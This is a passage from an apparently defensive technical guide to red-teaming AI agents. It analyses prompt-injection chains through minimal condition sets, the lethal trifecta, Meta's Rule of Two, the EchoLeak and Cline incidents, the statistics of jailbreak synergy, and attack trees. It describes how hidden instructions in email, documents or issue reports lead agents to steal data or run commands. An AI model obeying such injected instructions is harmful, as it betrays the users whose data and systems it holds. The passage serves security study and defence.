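Chance is another difficulty, since a language model may respond differently to the same input. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. If the tester removes a condition and the attack fails twenty times in a row, the removal may have had no effect, because the original attack would also fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). It takes 29 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%. Even 100 straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. If removing the condition lowers the true success rate from 10% to 2%, the condition made the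 attack easier but was not required.

How a tester removes a condition also matters. Someone who disables sending by disconnecting the assistant from the network may also stop it from reading mail, and then can't tell which change stopped the theft. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. Removing a tool is deterministic, while filtering for suspicious instructions is probabilistic. A filter that blocks one email therefore hasn't removed F1, because a differently worded email might still get through.

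### Minimal combinations

Let $V$ be the set of conditions a team has recorded. For any subset $S$ of $V$, let $h(S) = 1$ if a given harm can occur when exactly the conditions in $S$ hold, and $h(S) = 0$ if it can't. Then $S$ is a minimal combination for that harm if

$$h(S) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad h(T) = 0 \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S.$$

The first part means that the conditions in $S$ are sufficient, and the second that none of them is spare.

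Taken literally, the definition requires checking every smaller subset of the conditions. Three conditions have seven such subsets, including the empty one, whereas the removal test needs only three runs. The removal test is reliable if adding a condition never prevents the harm. It can fail when some conditions block others, but only in unusual cases, such as when two blockers cancel each other. A more likely problem is that a team tests an assistant that crashes on long messages, finds no theft, fixes the crash and does not test again.

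The minimal combinations for the mail theft follow from the preconditions and gains in the team's records, where either F1 or F2 opens the way to F3 and F4, and the theft needs both of those. In logical notation, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", the theft is possible when

$$(F_1 \lor F_2) \land F_3 \land F_4 \;=\; (F_1 \land F_3 \land F_4) \lor (F_2 \land F_3 \land F_4).$$

Five findings have 32 subsets, and six of these subsets allow the theft. Each of the six contains F3 and F4 together with F1, F2 or both, with or without F5. Discarding every set that contains a smaller sufficient set leaves {F1, F3, F4} and {F2, F3, F4}. F5 is in neither because adding or removing it never changes the outcome. The set {F1, F2, F3, F4} is sufficient but not minimal, since the outsider needs only one way in.

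The minimal combinations depend on the harm. Suppose the outsider wants the assistant to send fraudulent messages in the employee's name. This requires no private mail, so F3 is not needed, and either {F1, F4} or {F2, F4} is enough.

The result also depends on which conditions the team lists. The theft requires the assistant to be running, for example, but listing that would not be useful. A sensible list includes any condition that the company could change or that the attacker could not count on. So far the company has derived its two combinations only by reasoning, since nobody has yet run the theft from beginning to end.

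### The lethal trifecta

A team can look for some combinations before it has any findings by checking what an agent can do. The best-known rule of this kind comes from Simon Willison (2025), who warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data.

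Willison's explanation is that language models follow instructions wherever they find them. The user's request and a stranger's web page reach the model as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. The theft requires all three conditions. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't give the model instructions; without private data, there is nothing to steal; and without external communication, the attacker can't get the data out. He interprets external communication broadly, to include even a link for the user to click, since the link can carry data out.

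Willison particularly worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A user could create a dangerous combination by installing one supplier's tool that reads private files and another's that fetches web pages, without either supplier knowing about the other. In GitHub's official MCP connector, a single tool met all three conditions, since it could read reports filed by strangers, open private code and publish changes. According to Willison, when researchers report such thefts, vendors usually respond by closing the route through which data gets out.

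For the mail assistant, the trifecta corresponds closely to {F1, F3, F4} and {F2, F3, F4}. But F1 is a demonstrated flaw with a measured rate, whereas exposure to untrusted content only gives an attacker an opportunity. An agent with all three capabilities would be safe from this theft if its model never obeyed an attacker. Willison thinks, with good evidence, that developers shouldn't count on that. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that adapted to each defence. Willison (2025) recounts in *New prompt injection papers* that the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

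### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that deletes files on a stranger's orders does harm without sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31 and partly inspired by the trifecta, covers this case by widening the third condition. It gives an agent three possible properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
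- C: it can change state (for example by altering a file or making a booking) or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task requires all three in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

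Meta's main example is an imaginary Email-Bot, which resembles the mail assistant. It reads incoming messages (A), has access to the user's inbox (B) and can send mail (C). A spam message instructs it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this:

- Keep B and C. The bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the hidden instruction never reaches the model.
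- Keep A and C. The bot works without sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment, so obeying the instruction does no meaningful damage.
- Keep A and B. The bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, so the stolen mail doesn't get out.

Each design has a drawback. A bot that ignores strangers is little help with an ordinary inbox, and it is still exposed if an attacker takes over a friend's account. Without access to private mail, the bot can do little as a mail assistant. Keeping A and B is probably the most practical choice for this product, but then its safety depends on how carefully people read the drafts, and Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

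An agent may also change its configuration during a session if this stops an attack from completing the chain from A through B to C. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently gives up the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change must be permanent because any hostile text the agent read online is still in its context. If the agent could communicate again after opening private files, an attacker could use that text to steal them.

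Developers should also be careful when an agent keeps notes between sessions. Suppose it reads a hostile web page on Monday, with no access to private data, and saves a summary. On Tuesday it reads the summary in a session where it has private data and can send messages. Each session seems to have only two properties, unless the developer counts the agent's own notes as untrustworthy input.

Willison at first thought that adding "change state" solved the trifecta's main limitation, but he soon pointed out that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. The rule protects an agent from a given harm only if no two of the properties are enough to cause it. That is true of data theft, but the fraudulent messages in the employee's name seem to need only A and C.

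Someone who helped write the rule replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can act freely only where nothing important is at stake. On this reading, an agent that can send mail from an employee's account presumably has B already. This answers the objection but makes developers' work harder, because they need to know everything the agent's actions can affect.

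The word "Safe" in Meta's original diagram strengthened the objection. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram labelled the overlap of any two circles "Safe" and the centre "Danger". Meta later changed the label on the pairs to "lower risk". The same author accepted the criticism and called the rule a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection. Meta's article says that the rule supplements ordinary security principles and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its replies.

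### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the team's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later analysed the public record without reproducing the attack. Their accounts suggest the following conditions:

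| Condition | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|
| Copilot can retrieve a stranger's email when it answers a question | The attacker can't give Copilot instructions |
| The filter for hidden instructions misses this one | The attacker has to find another wording |
| Copilot uses the stranger's email and internal data together | Copilot has no secrets to give away |
| The filter on Copilot's replies leaves an outward link in place | The data has no way out through the reply |
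| The browser's list of permitted sites leaves an automatic way out | The theft still works, but only if the employee clicks |

The last row shows why a team has to define the harm before it applies the removal test. The automatic route was necessary for theft without a click, but not for theft in general. Aim Labs also found two outward routes that were partly interchangeable. One required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker, and the other required no action. Other steps only raised the chance of success or made the theft harder to notice.

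The official vulnerability record shows little of this structure. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak as a single vulnerability with one type of weakness, command injection, and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Willison immediately recognised the trifecta in EchoLeak. The email was untrusted content, Copilot had access to private data, and the link allowed external communication.

Public accounts do not establish which fix broke the combination. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Microsoft said it had updated its products before the flaw affected any customers, but gave no details. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from incoming external content, and reported options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Either would fit Microsoft's stated policy of designing systems so that a successful injection does no harm, partly by blocking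 known ways of getting data out. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April 2025 and new problems surfaced in May, which might be expected if the first fix had left an interchangeable route open.

Reddy and Gujral also list in a table which defences should stop which step, but this is not a removal test. They describe some entries as results from "our tests", although elsewhere they say they ran no experiments. They also contradict themselves on whether separating external from internal content would have been enough. In the table, this measure fails to stop the theft, but in the text they say it could have blocked EchoLeak. The text is more convincing because complete separation would remove a condition that the attack needs.

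A year later, the security firm Varonis found another chain of three flaws in the same product's enterprise search. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that each flaw alone "might seem manageable". Together, they let an attacker steal mail and files after one click. Microsoft had broken the EchoLeak combination, but Copilot still had access to private data, and Varonis found new ways to give it instructions and to get the data out.

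### The Cline compromise

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users file on its public GitHub repository. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands while it processed one. A stranger could therefore hide instructions in a report and have the agent carry them out.

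The agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing new releases (Willison, 2026). But it shared a cache, a store of files saved for reuse, with a separate automated process that published nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could use the cache to take over the nightly process, which held publishing credentials. Khan (2026), who discovered the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials were as powerful as the ones for production releases.

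An outsider could publish a false release only if the sorting agent read strangers' reports, could run commands and shared a cache with the nightly process, and if the nightly process held credentials that worked for production releases. A review of the sorting agent alone could have missed the last two conditions, because they also involve the nightly process.

Under the Rule of Two, a developer could easily have classified this agent as having only A and C, the pair Willison objected to, because it read untrustworthy text (A) and ran commands (C) but had no secrets and could not change the code. On Meta's broader reading, the agent also had B, because its commands could affect the release process through the cache. Both readings are reasonable, but only someone who already knew about the cache would have reached the second.

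Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and Cline did not respond until he made it public on February 9. The company then removed the sorting agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the credentials for two marketplaces that distribute its editor extension. For npm, a registry from which programmers install software packages, it deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

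The false release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which isn't necessarily the number of machines. The release installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, without the user's consent. Rizwan describes this as benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the attacker changed nothing else of substance. But OpenClaw has full system access, and the attacker could have used the same credential to release something much worse.

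Removing the sorting agent would have broken the combination in January, but by February 9 the attacker no longer needed it, because someone had apparently already used it to obtain the npm credential. The same flaw had exposed the credentials for the two marketplaces, but Cline replaced those in time, and nobody published a false version there. This is weaker evidence than a removal test, because the attacker may never have tried the marketplaces. Still, it suggests that once an attacker has obtained something lasting from an early step, a team should test the remaining steps as a new combination that starts from there.

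Cline has since stopped using caches in any process that handles publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a particular automated run. It also now checks that old credentials have stopped working, because in February its management page showed no active credentials while the exposed one still worked.

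## Measuring whether techniques strengthen or weaken each other

In the mail assistant's records, a hidden instruction works in 20% of trials when it arrives in an email (F1) and in 10% when it is in a shared document (F2). Suppose the red team plants it in both places and it works in 25% of trials. The two routes strengthen each other if 25% is higher than the rate we would expect if neither affected the other, but there is more than one reasonable way to calculate that rate.

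Pharmacologists face the same question when they combine two drugs. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a paper on antibiotics, explains that researchers must choose a model of "no interaction" before calling a combination synergistic (stronger than expected) or antagonistic (weaker than expected). An interaction effect between two attack techniques is likewise the difference between their joint rate and a stated baseline, so a claim of synergy has no definite meaning without that baseline.

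### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the higher of the two single-technique rates, here 20%. The joint rate of 25% is five percentage points higher, so an attacker who already uses the mail route does better by adding the document.

The independence prediction is more demanding. If the two routes work independently, with rates $a$ and $b$, the attack fails only when both fail, so the expected joint rate is

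$$1-(1-a)(1-b) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 28\%.$$

The same 25% is three points below this baseline. The formula goes back to Bliss, who, according to *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, was considering an organism exposed to two poisons that perhaps damage different vital systems. The formula also gives the success rate an attacker could expect from trying two techniques separately and counting a success if either works.

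The prediction is too high if both techniques tend to work on the same easy targets. Bliss allowed for this with a correlation $r$. In the version given in *Drug Combinations*, with $a$ as the higher rate, the expected joint rate is

$$a + b(1-a)(1-r).$$

At $r=0$ this equals the independence prediction, and at $r=1$ it falls to the better single rate, so values of $r$ between 0 and 1 cover the range between the two baselines. A joint rate of 25% corresponds to $r = 0.375$, so the company could explain its result without any interaction, as two routes that often succeed in the same trials.

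Such overlap is probably common, judging by measurements of layered defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open model, using 100 harmful requests. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. If two attack techniques with success rates of 10% and 20% overlapped as strongly as those two runs, at least one would work on only about 21% of requests, so a 25% success rate for the two combined would count as a gain. A team can avoid guessing at the correlation by testing both techniques on the same requests and counting those on which at least one worked.

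The independence prediction is also less suitable for techniques that exploit the same weakness. It predicts that a technique that works 20% of the time would work 36% of the time when combined with itself, but rewording a request twice is unlikely to achieve that. Pharmacologists have a separate rule, Loewe additivity, for drugs that act on the same target, which treats one drug as if it were a dose of the other. Jailbreaks have no obvious dose, so the higher of the two techniques' individual success rates is probably the fairer baseline for these pairs.

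The third baseline comes from logistic regression and requires a two-by-two experiment, with four groups of trials: neither technique, only one, only the other, and both. Logistic regression works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when a technique is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2.$$

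The last coefficient, $\beta_{12}$, is the interaction term. If it is zero, each technique multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present. A positive value means the joint odds are higher than those factors predict. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* uses the same equation to look for side effects that two drugs cause together.

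### The rate without any technique

The logistic baseline requires the success rate of requests that use neither technique, and this rate is not always close to zero. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe replies to requests without any attack ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. For sexual content, adding jailbreaks lowered the share to 17.67%.

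The plain rate also affects the independence prediction, because both single rates include requests that would have worked anyway and the simple formula counts those twice. Dividing $(1-a)(1-b)$ by the failure rate of the plain request corrects for this. The next table gives the joint rate that counts as "no interaction" for two jailbreaks that succeed 10% and 20% of the time. It includes a baseline from epidemiology that adds each technique's gain over the plain request.

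| Plain request succeeds | Better single rate | Independence, corrected | Added gains | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 28% | 30% | Undefined |
| 2% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 58% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If plain requests succeed 2% of the time, an observed joint rate of 25% exceeds only the success rate of the better technique alone. If they succeed 5% of the time, the joint rate is slightly above the independence prediction, equal to the prediction from adding the two techniques' gains, and well below the logistic prediction. If they succeed 10% of the time, the joint rate exceeds every baseline, because the weaker technique works no better alone than a plain request.

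*Annual Research Review*, a paper on neurodevelopmental disorders, warns that for yes-or-no outcomes even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. It notes general agreement that public health work should use the additive scale, which concerns absolute numbers of cases, whereas a multiplicative scale can suit research into mechanisms. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* reports that Rothman and other epidemiologists also consider the additive scale more meaningful. A red team that wants to know how many more harmful replies an attacker could get is also interested in absolute numbers, so it has the same reason to prefer the additive scale. Logistic regression is still useful when an experiment varies many factors at once, but the team should convert its results back into rates before calling anything a synergy.

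### A test of 132 pairs

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of prompt transformations, which are simple jailbreak methods such as rewording a request or translating it. They built 12 transformations, each carried out by a language model following their instructions, and used the output of one as the input of the next. Since order matters, this gives 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. They applied every pair to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and sent the results to DeepSeek's chat model and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They did not test longer chains because the cost rises exponentially with length.

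A reply counted as a successful attack if one automated judge found it unsafe and another found that it did what the original request wanted. Each pair of transformations also had to meet two criteria. "Completeness" required both transformations to be recognisable in the final prompt, because the second sometimes erases the first, leaving a test of only one technique. "Validity" required the pair to succeed more often than either transformation did alone. For each model, Bugnot and colleagues set aside the pairs with fewer complete prompts than the median, which was 134 for DeepSeek.

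On average, a transformation used alone succeeded 11.9% of the time against DeepSeek, 14.8% against GPT-3.5 and 7.0% against GPT-4. One technique raised these averages by succeeding 47% to 70% of the time. Without it, they would be 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs, depending on the model, met both criteria, and no pair improved on all three models.

The baseline was much harder to beat for some pairs than for others. The 22 pairs, out of 132, that include the exceptional technique each had to beat a success rate of 47% or more. One table in the paper marks one of these pairs as gaining on all three models, which seems to contradict the main finding, but according to the text, such pairs improve only on their weaker technique. Two other techniques never succeeded alone against either OpenAI model, so a combination of them would have beaten the baseline there with a single success.

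Using the simple independence prediction as a stricter baseline would have left fewer synergies. That prediction is always at least as high as the better technique's rate on its own, so every pair that failed the validity criterion would have failed the stricter test too.

The automated judges made some mistakes. The safety judge, based on GPT-4o mini, agreed with human labels on 94.35% of a public dataset of 10,798 model outputs. The judges that checked completeness were right 91.67% of the time on 266 prompts the researchers labelled by hand. Completeness depends on two of these judgments, so if their errors are independent, both are right about 84% of the time. Bugnot and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the judge that decided whether a reply fulfilled the request.

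The safety judge's error rate of nearly 6% could matter a lot, because most techniques have success rates below 10% when used alone. False alarms can't have been that frequent on plain refusals, or no technique would have scored 0%. But replies to disguised requests may be harder to judge than the outputs in the public dataset, and the judge may make more mistakes on some transformations than on others.

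### Gains that could come from selection

Under the validity criterion, Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's rate only on prompts where both transformations survived, but they calculated the rate for each single technique on all 520 prompts. If the surviving prompts were easier than the rest, combining techniques would seem to raise the rate even if it had no effect.

Suppose half of the 520 requests are easy and half are hard, and a technique succeeds on 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 20%. If a second transformation contributes nothing, and both transformations survive on 200 easy requests and 60 hard ones, the pair succeeds on about 66 of these 260, or 25%, but the five-point increase comes entirely from leaving out more of the hard requests.

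This could have happened in practice, because a language model did the rewriting and may have refused to rewrite the most blatant requests. A refusal would have counted as a failure in the single rates, but the completeness check would have excluded it from the joint rate. The bias could also hide real gains if both transformations survived more often on hard requests. Calculating all three rates on the same prompts would remove the bias.

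### Gains that could come from chance

The validity criterion accepts any excess, however small, and Bugnot and colleagues report no test of whether the gains are statistically significant. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a measured rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{520}} \approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

for a rate of 25% on 520 prompts. On 134 prompts it is about 3.7 points. The single rate has an error of its own, so the difference between 25% and 20% has a standard error of about 2.6 points if both come from 520 prompts, and 4.1 points if the joint rate comes from only 134. A five-point gain is a little under two standard errors in the larger sample, just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the smaller one it is unremarkable.

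A pair that did exactly as well as its stronger technique would pass the criterion about half the time by luck. After the filter, roughly 66 of the 132 pairs remained for each model. If Bugnot and colleagues calculated their shares from all 132 pairs, as their formula indicates, then the overall shares of 5% to 14% mean that about 10% to 28% of the remaining pairs passed. That is well below half, so many pairs must have been weaker than their stronger technique alone. The finding that chaining usually doesn't help is therefore fairly secure. The few apparent synergies are less secure, because they could be real effects, luck or a mixture.

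Chance could also explain why no pair improved on all three models, which Bugnot and colleagues attribute to differences in how developers trained the models. Suppose the same 66 pairs survived the filter on every model and then passed at random, at rates of 10%, 20% and 28% (the middle figure is a guess). On average, about 0.4 pairs would pass on all three models, so usually none would.

Testing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance. About 198 comparisons remained across the three models. With a 5% significance threshold, the team could have found about ten significant gains even if no pair had a real advantage. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to about 0.025%. To meet that threshold, a pair with 134 complete prompts would need to beat a technique that succeeds 20% of the time by roughly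 15 percentage points.

The age of the models is another limitation. Both OpenAI models date from 2023, and all three were old by late 2026. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because they blocked direct requests but not every weak jailbreak, which is sensible for an experiment that needs some attacks to succeed. The resulting percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

### Newer measurements

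Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, ran a complete two-by-two experiment with prompt injections. Their target was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. The 510 test cases crossed 30 attacker goals with 17 user situations. Wu and Lim added two phrases, common in prompt injections, that are supposed to make an instruction more forceful. They tested each case five times with neither phrase, with each alone and with both, for 2,550 calls per group. Jev chose the attacker's action this often:

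| | Without phrase B | With phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Without phrase A | 2.0% | 0% |
| With phrase A | 2.2% | 0% |

Phrase B eliminated the few successes, whether or not phrase A was added. On the additive scale, the interaction is 0 − 2.2 − 0 + 2.0 = −0.2 points. An ordinary logistic regression can't give a finite estimate because two groups have odds of zero.

Jev also outputs a probability for each action, which allows a finer measurement. Compared with clean input, the malicious instruction raised the probability of the attacker's action by 4.3 points on its own, 3.7 with phrase A, 1.1 with phrase B and 0.9 with both. By this measure, the additive interaction is about +0.4 points, apparently because phrase B left little of the instruction's effect for phrase A to reduce. The interaction has opposite signs under the two measures, but it is too small to matter in practice under either.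 This null result covers only two phrases and one unusual model, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

Wu and Lim's method of calculating uncertainty is more widely useful. The unmodified attack succeeded reliably in 9 of 510 cases, or 1.8%. Treating those cases as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 3.3%. But the successes all came from one attacker goal, so the cases were not independent. Wu and Lim repeatedly resampled whole goals and whole user situations, and got an interval of 0% to 6.3%. Many red-team datasets contain groups of related prompts, and ignoring the groups makes small differences look more certain than they are.

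The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers flagship models from mid-2026. Its 67 jailbreak techniques can form more than 100 million variants, far too many to run, so one part of the study sampled combinations at random. For each technique, the researchers compared the success rates of variants with and without it. Some techniques had almost no effect on average, and others lowered the success rate.

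That average doesn't measure interaction, because a technique that adds eight points in half of its combinations and subtracts eight in the other half would average zero despite interacting strongly with others. The study also found that expert-designed combinations did better than random ones on every susceptible model. The experts may have found techniques that strengthen each other, but they also favoured techniques with positive average effects, which alone might explain the difference.

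A regression on such data could include interaction terms. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used this approach to test whether the place where an attacker hides a prompt injection matters equally for 13 models. It fitted logistic regressions to 6,830 attempts, with and without terms for the interaction between model and place. The 12 interaction terms improved the fit by 1,036 on a standard measure, compared with about 12 expected by chance. This interaction is between an attack and a model, not between two techniques, but the result makes it more plausible that two techniques could reinforce each other on one model but not on another.

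Some researchers report much stronger combinations. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports one combination whose success rate was about four times the sum of its parts' rates. This was against one defence on one model, and one part was apparently given a single attempt while the combination was given many. *AttackEval* (2026) found that combined prompt injections succeeded almost every time on a controlled test system, but cautions that real models may behave less consistently. Near-perfect success also makes an interaction hard to measure, because two techniques that work 80% and 90% of the time would already be expected to succeed 98% of the time together if they were independent.

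*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that "attackers win by recombining components" and gives three pieces of evidence. In an earlier experiment, stacked separators, which mark off injected text from its surroundings, did better than single ones. The study of human testers in Rome found that people often combine jailbreak techniques, and real attacks have included more stages over time. Only the separator experiment compares a combination with its parts. The other two, like the dictionary of jailbreak skills, show that attackers combine techniques, but not that the techniques strengthen each other.

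The Rome data show little sign of synergy. In Giarrusso and colleagues' figures, the two techniques with the most successes when used alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%) and 12 of 41 (29%), about the same as the best pair's 30%. But participants chose their own techniques, so these numbers can't rule out synergy.

### What a sounder experiment would need

A sounder test would choose a baseline before anyone sees the results and run all four groups, including the plain request, on the same prompts. It would also add a neutral control, because combining techniques usually makes a prompt longer, and length alone might affect the model. Wu and Lim used such a control in a separate experiment, comparing a claim that the malicious text was relevant with a neutral sentence in the same position.

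Each group also needs the same number of attempts, because the judge's mistakes accumulate with repetition just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes will produce at least one false success on about 60% of requests after 90 attempts, according to the formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which assumes independent mistakes.

Researchers comparing a combination of techniques with its parts should put equal effort into tuning each. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that a jailbreak's success can vary substantially with settings such as the template or the number of conversation rounds. They propose reporting how much success varies across settings and how many targets at least one variant reaches. If a team tunes a combination carefully but tests each part with one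 arbitrary setting, it may mistake the effect of tuning for synergy.

Using the same prompts for every group also allows a paired analysis, which is often more sensitive. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, used a common test for two proportions and acknowledged that the test ignores pairing. Suppose a single technique succeeds on 104 of 520 prompts and a pair of techniques succeeds on 130. The unpaired test gives a probability of about 5% that a difference this large would arise by chance. If 80 prompts are successes for both, another 50 are successes only for the pair and 24 only for the single technique, and a paired test gives a probability of about 0.3%.

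For larger experiments, the regression that Feffer and colleagues used to study red-team instructions is a good starting point. Their model of 20,812 replies allows the underlying success rate to vary by risk type, source template and target model, so an easy target doesn't distort the other estimates. To measure interactions, a team could add a product term for each pair of techniques it plans to test.

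A team that tests many pairs also has to correct for the number of tests. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, made 108 comparisons and used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by 108, the next smallest with 5% divided by 107, and so on until one fails. Ten comparisons passed. The study's 40 trials per condition were enough because some defences changed the success rate by nearly 100 points, but that number would miss most five-point interactions. The researchers also removed deliberate randomness from the model's output, so repeated trials were nearly identical and added less information than 40 independent ones.

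Another way to deal with many comparisons is to search for promising pairs on half of the prompts and test only those pairs on the other half. This leaves fewer prompts for each test, and detecting interactions takes many prompts because each estimate combines the random errors of four groups. With rates of about 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, an unpaired experiment would need roughly 1,500 prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point interaction on the additive scale. With 520 prompts per group, it could reliably detect only interactions of about 8.5 points or more.

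The mail assistant's records are far smaller, with 200 trials for F1 and 50 for F2, so the independence prediction of 28% has a 95% interval of about 20% to 36%. Even if the company measured the joint rate perfectly and found it was 25%, it could not tell whether the two routes help or hinder each other.

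## Linking findings into attack trees and attack graphs

A text search is enough to link the mail assistant's five findings. With several hundred findings, a team needs a map of all the links so that readers can trace how an outsider's initial capabilities could lead to a harm. An attack tree starts from one harm and works backwards to the conditions it requires, while an attack graph usually starts from what the attacker already has and works forwards.

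### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and each level below it breaks the goal into smaller ones, down to leaves that are single actions or conditions. At an OR node, the attacker needs any one of the branches below. At an AND node, the attacker needs all of them. Some trees also have an ordered AND, which requires all the branches in a fixed sequence, as Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*. The theft of mail looks like this:

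- Private mail reaches the outsider (ordered AND)
  - First, the assistant accepts the outsider's instruction (OR)
    - It obeys instructions hidden in mail (F1)
    - It obeys instructions hidden in shared documents (F2)
  - Then it hands over the mail (AND)
    - It can read the whole mailbox (F3)
    - It sends data out without confirmation (F4)

To read the minimal combinations off a tree, a team works upwards from the leaves and keeps, at each node, a list of the sets of conditions that are enough to reach it. A leaf's list contains only the leaf. At an OR node, the team copies every set from every branch. At an AND node, ordered or not, it takes one set from each branch, in every possible way, and merges them. If $M_i$ is the list for branch $i$ of a node with $k$ branches, then

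$$M_{\text{OR}} = M_1 \cup \dots \cup M_k, \qquad M_{\text{AND}} = \{\,S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k : S_i \in M_i\,\}.$$

Finally, the team removes any set that contains another set on the same list. In the example, the OR node has the list {F1}, {F2}, and the AND node below the root has {F3, F4}. Merging them at the root gives {F1, F3, F4} and {F2, F3, F4}, the same two combinations found by checking all 32 subsets. The merged sets no longer show the order of the steps, so the team should keep the tree as well.

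These lists can get long. A harm with three stages and ten alternatives at each has only 30 leaves but 1,000 minimal combinations.

An attack tree also needs a root, which is the attacker's goal. Eze and colleagues, who study intruders in buildings and networks of connected devices, point out that a defender who spots a break-in often doesn't know what the intruder is after, and so can't draw a tree. A red team is better placed because it can choose the harm to put at the root. But it will only draw trees for harms that someone has thought of, and nobody had recorded the theft of mail.

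### Attack graphs

An attack graph doesn't require the team to choose a harm in advance. The team matches gains to preconditions until nothing new turns up. Suppose the attacker can send the employee mail but can't edit shared documents:

1. List what the attacker has at the start. Here that is one fact, the ability to send the employee mail.
2. Look for findings whose preconditions are all on the list, and add their gains. F1 qualifies, so the list now also includes "assistant follows attacker's instructions". F2 doesn't, because it requires editing a document.
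3. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing. The next pass adds the gains from F3 and F4, which are making use of private mail and having data sent outside.
4. Compare the list with the conditions for each harm. The theft requires both of the facts just added, so it is possible.
5. Trace each harm back to the starting facts. This one runs from the incoming mail through F1 to F3 and F4.

Step 4 depends on a rule that isn't in any of the findings, so someone has to write down that access to private mail plus a way to send data out amounts to theft. F5 is never used because it involves a user provoking the assistant, and this attacker is an outsider who only sends mail. If the attacker were an employee, the starting list and the graph would both be different.

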